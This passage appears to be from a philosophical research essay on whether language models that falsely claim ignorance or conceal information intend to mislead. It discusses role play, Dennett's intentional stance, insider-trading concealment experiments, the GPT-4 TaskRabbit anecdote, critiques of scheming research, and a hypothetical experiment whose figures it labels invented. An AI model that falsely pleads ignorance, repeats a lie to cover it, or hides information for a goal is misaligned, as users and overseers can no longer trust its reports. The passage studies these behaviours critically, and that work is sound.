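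Nobody seems to have run this test on refusals of dangerous requests. A researcher could run it with a harmless fact that a model often claims not to know. If the model stops claiming ignorance when the user already knows the fact, but not when somebody else knows it instead, the claim depends on what the user knows. This would be the best evidence yet that the model aims to mislead. However, people in the training text also adapt their lies to their listeners, so a model that imitates them well would produce the same result.

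### Whether the deceiver is only a character

Shanahan and colleagues think that a chat model can play a deceptive character but has no beliefs or intentions of its own in the literal sense. They say the model continues text to fit the part described so far, and that it is "role-play all the way down." They illustrate this with a game of twenty questions in which the model never settles on an object. If a player gives up and asks for the answer twice, the model may name two different objects, each consistent with its earlier answers.

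This explains why a model playing a careful assistant might refuse with the excuse such an assistant would give. It is less clear how far the account applies to current products. Shanahan and colleagues focus on base models, which have had only the first stage of training, and acknowledge that the distinction between the model and its characters may start to break down after reinforcement learning. Developers now train one assistant character very thoroughly. If that character gives the same false reason in almost every conversation, calling the character a role does little to explain why.

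Role play is a serious problem for tests that assign the model a role, because a model playing a deceptive character may have no deceptive intent to detect. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes this point about MASK, a benchmark that puts models in situations where they might lie. When the researchers asked models directly about the scenarios, larger and newer models generally found most of them unconvincing. The question itself may have prompted the doubt, so this does not establish that the models treated the scenarios as fiction while answering them.

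Shkolnikov also tested whether a character pursues the goal its prompt gives it. When "yes" was the honest answer and concealing the tip protected Alpha's gains, telling Alpha to maximise quarterly returns made concealment 12 percentage points more likely for Gemma and 9 for Qwen. If the models had been pursuing returns, the instruction should have made concealment less likely when concealment lost the gains, but it still made it 3 points more likely for Gemma and 4 for Qwen. The models may have been imitating how a profit-seeking trader talks more than working out what would pay. However, they did not reliably register the payoffs in Shkolnikov's checks, so they may have missed that concealment now cost money.

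The last experiment concerned where the deceptive strategy comes from. In one condition, the prompt gave Alpha a goal and a reason to hide the tip. In another, it also told Alpha to attribute the trade to public analysis and leave out the source. Adding these instructions raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, so a motive and an opportunity had much less effect than explicit instructions. The result does not rule out that models can devise such a strategy themselves, but any strategy they did produce could have come from their training text.

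It may make no difference to the user whether the model or a character it was playing did the deceiving. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that someone whom a chat model tricks into sending money has lost real money. But the difference matters to a developer, who could remove a deceptive role by changing the prompt, while a stable aim to deceive might survive that change.

### What it takes to have an intention

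The argument so far has treated an aim as something a model either has or lacks. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) offers a different way to decide whether it has one. We can predict what a thing will do from its physics, or from its design, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time it is set for. We can also take the "intentional stance", which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. A chess player takes this stance when she expects a computer not to capture a knight because it would then lose a rook.

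Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer." *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the stance as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about a thing's real nature. That is true of the decision to adopt the stance, which Dennett says we are free to make, but he holds that whether the stance works is an objective fact.

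Dennett does not count everything as having beliefs and desires. Saying that a lectern wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there predicts only that it will not move, which we already knew. If a model gives the same sentence after every refusal, saying that it aims to mislead adds equally little to the explanation. Such an aim would start to help explain the model's behaviour if it predicted something that this pattern did not, such as a different excuse for a listener who knows more.

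Dennett also thinks that in cases such as self-deception there may be no fact about exactly what a person believes. Rationalisation is close to self-deception, so on his view there might be no fact about whether a rationalising model intends to mislead.

Other philosophers are more willing to credit models with beliefs and intentions. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that if having attitudes means behaving in ways that those attitudes explain well, a model's use of new names to refer to things is evidence that it has beliefs, desires and intentions. Language agents are systems built around a language model that also store their goals and plans as text. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that many theories of belief and desire imply that these agents have both, but acknowledges that theorists who require a humanlike internal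 organisation may disagree.

Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious than either. They find good evidence of representation but call the evidence for beliefs and desires inconclusive, mainly because small changes in a prompt can greatly change what a model does. They suggest that each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own goals. Even if they are right, showing that a model can have intentions does not show that it intended to mislead, since people also have intentions and still give false reasons without meaning to mislead.

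A third group defends calling models deceptive without settling whether they have intentions. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to promote some outcome other than the truth. Their definition does not require that the model aim to produce false beliefs. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), counts a signal as deceptive if it leads the receiver to form false beliefs and act on them in ways that benefit the sender. It still considers analysing intention essential where a model's goals are explicit or its reasoning suggests strategic manipulation.

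These definitions are useful for safety, because a developer has reason to fix a false claim of ignorance whatever caused it. They make it easier to call the model deceptive, but they don't show that it intended to mislead. A stock sentence that regularly misleads users might count as deception under either definition, even if the model produced it without any aim.

Word choice may still affect what people do. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, considers it harmless to say "My phone thinks we're in the car park", because nobody then asks the phone to try harder. But people do ask chat models to be honest next time, and ask why they lied. The answer is also generated text, and may be no more faithful than the first explanation.

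### The lessons of ape-language research

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on whether AI systems "scheme", meaning covertly pursue goals their developers do not want, with attempts by several research teams in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. In that earlier research, a chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and reportedly signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The paper's authors work at the UK AI Security Institute and say they take the risk of scheming seriously.

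The ape researchers recorded impressive signs but did not work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the signs they hoped to see. In his longest "sentence", Nim used 16 signs to ask repeatedly for an orange. Terrace proposed that the apes had learned to keep signing until food arrived.

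Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in studies of AI scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theory and exaggerated language. In one of the best-known anecdotes, GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, would solve a test meant to block computer programs. Summerfield and colleagues note that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had browsed the site for the model because it couldn't browse the site itself.

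The same criticisms apply to some work on rationalisation. A chain of thought in which the model imagines that the user is a security professional is as memorable as "water bird", but it needs to be compared with a baseline. Models may speculate about users in much the same way when a request is harmless, and researchers could count how often they do. Prompting is also a problem, because in some of Howe and Carroll's tests the instructions came close to asking the model for a rationalisation.

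Summerfield and colleagues would allow words such as "deception", but they ask researchers to use this one only after showing that the model privately keeps an accurate representation of the facts while giving false information. Work on censored models comes closest to meeting this condition, because Qwen3-32B could identify most of its own false answers, but only when researchers asked it afterwards.

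One could argue that developers should act on weak evidence of scheming because scheming could be catastrophic. Summerfield and colleagues reply that the stakes should not change how anyone assesses the evidence. These positions are compatible, because a developer can add a safeguard when a model has given false reasons, or might do so, without claiming to know that it meant to mislead anyone.

The comparison with apes has limits. As Summerfield and colleagues concede, chimpanzees, unlike language models, were not becoming more capable every few months. Researchers can also rerun a model from the same point in its reasoning hundreds of times, changing one sentence or one direction in the activations, whereas Terrace had only his recordings.

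### One transcript, described twice

Suppose a woman writing a local history asks a chat model which poison a Victorian murderer used. In its chain of thought the model writes, "The user is asking about a poison, so I should be careful." It answers that it has no information about the poison and recommends the town archive. She asks if it is sure, and it replies that the surviving records do not name one.

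Described in terms of motives, the model knew the name of the poison, realised that it was dangerous, and decided to keep the name from her by pretending not to know it. On this description, it told a second lie to protect the first when she grew suspicious.

Now suppose a researcher asks the question in 20 new conversations under each of four conditions. All the results are invented.

| Condition | Claims to have no information | Names the poison | Openly declines |
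|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 17 | 0 | 3 |
| "Substance" replaces "poison" | 1 | 18 | 1 |
| User mentions a trial report that names the poison, and has read it | 16 | 1 | 3 |
| User mentions the same report, but only the archivist has read it | 17 | 0 | 3 |

She also asks about the murderer's garden, a question the model normally answers, and inserts the words "I have no information about" at the start of its reply. The model completes the sentence. When she asks if it is sure, it repeats the claim in 16 of 20 conversations.

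The observations alone are less dramatic. The model can usually name the poison, but it rarely does so when the question contains the word "poison". Instead, it usually claims to have no information, and it does this about equally often whether or not the user has already read the name. Once such a claim is in the conversation, the model tends to repeat it, even if the researcher wrote it.

The model's claim to have no information is false. But changing one word nearly eliminated the claim without changing any danger in the answer, so the results don't support the premise that the model was responding to danger. A learned formula would explain the first false claim, and consistency with earlier text would explain the second. The model may also have been imitating people who plead ignorance. It may have been playing a role too, since the researcher did not vary the prompt that sets one up.

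She has not ruled out an aim to mislead. Twenty conversations could be too few to show a modest difference between the two users, and the model might have a crude aim to mislead that ignores what the user knows. But an aim of that kind would predict nothing here that the formula doesn't already predict.

If the model had instead claimed ignorance in only 2 of 20 conversations when the user had read the report, but still in 17 of 20 when only the archivist had read it, a fixed formula could not explain the difference. The main explanations left would be a habit of pleasing judges, imitation of a skilled liar, a deceptive character and an aim to mislead. The researcher would next change the role.
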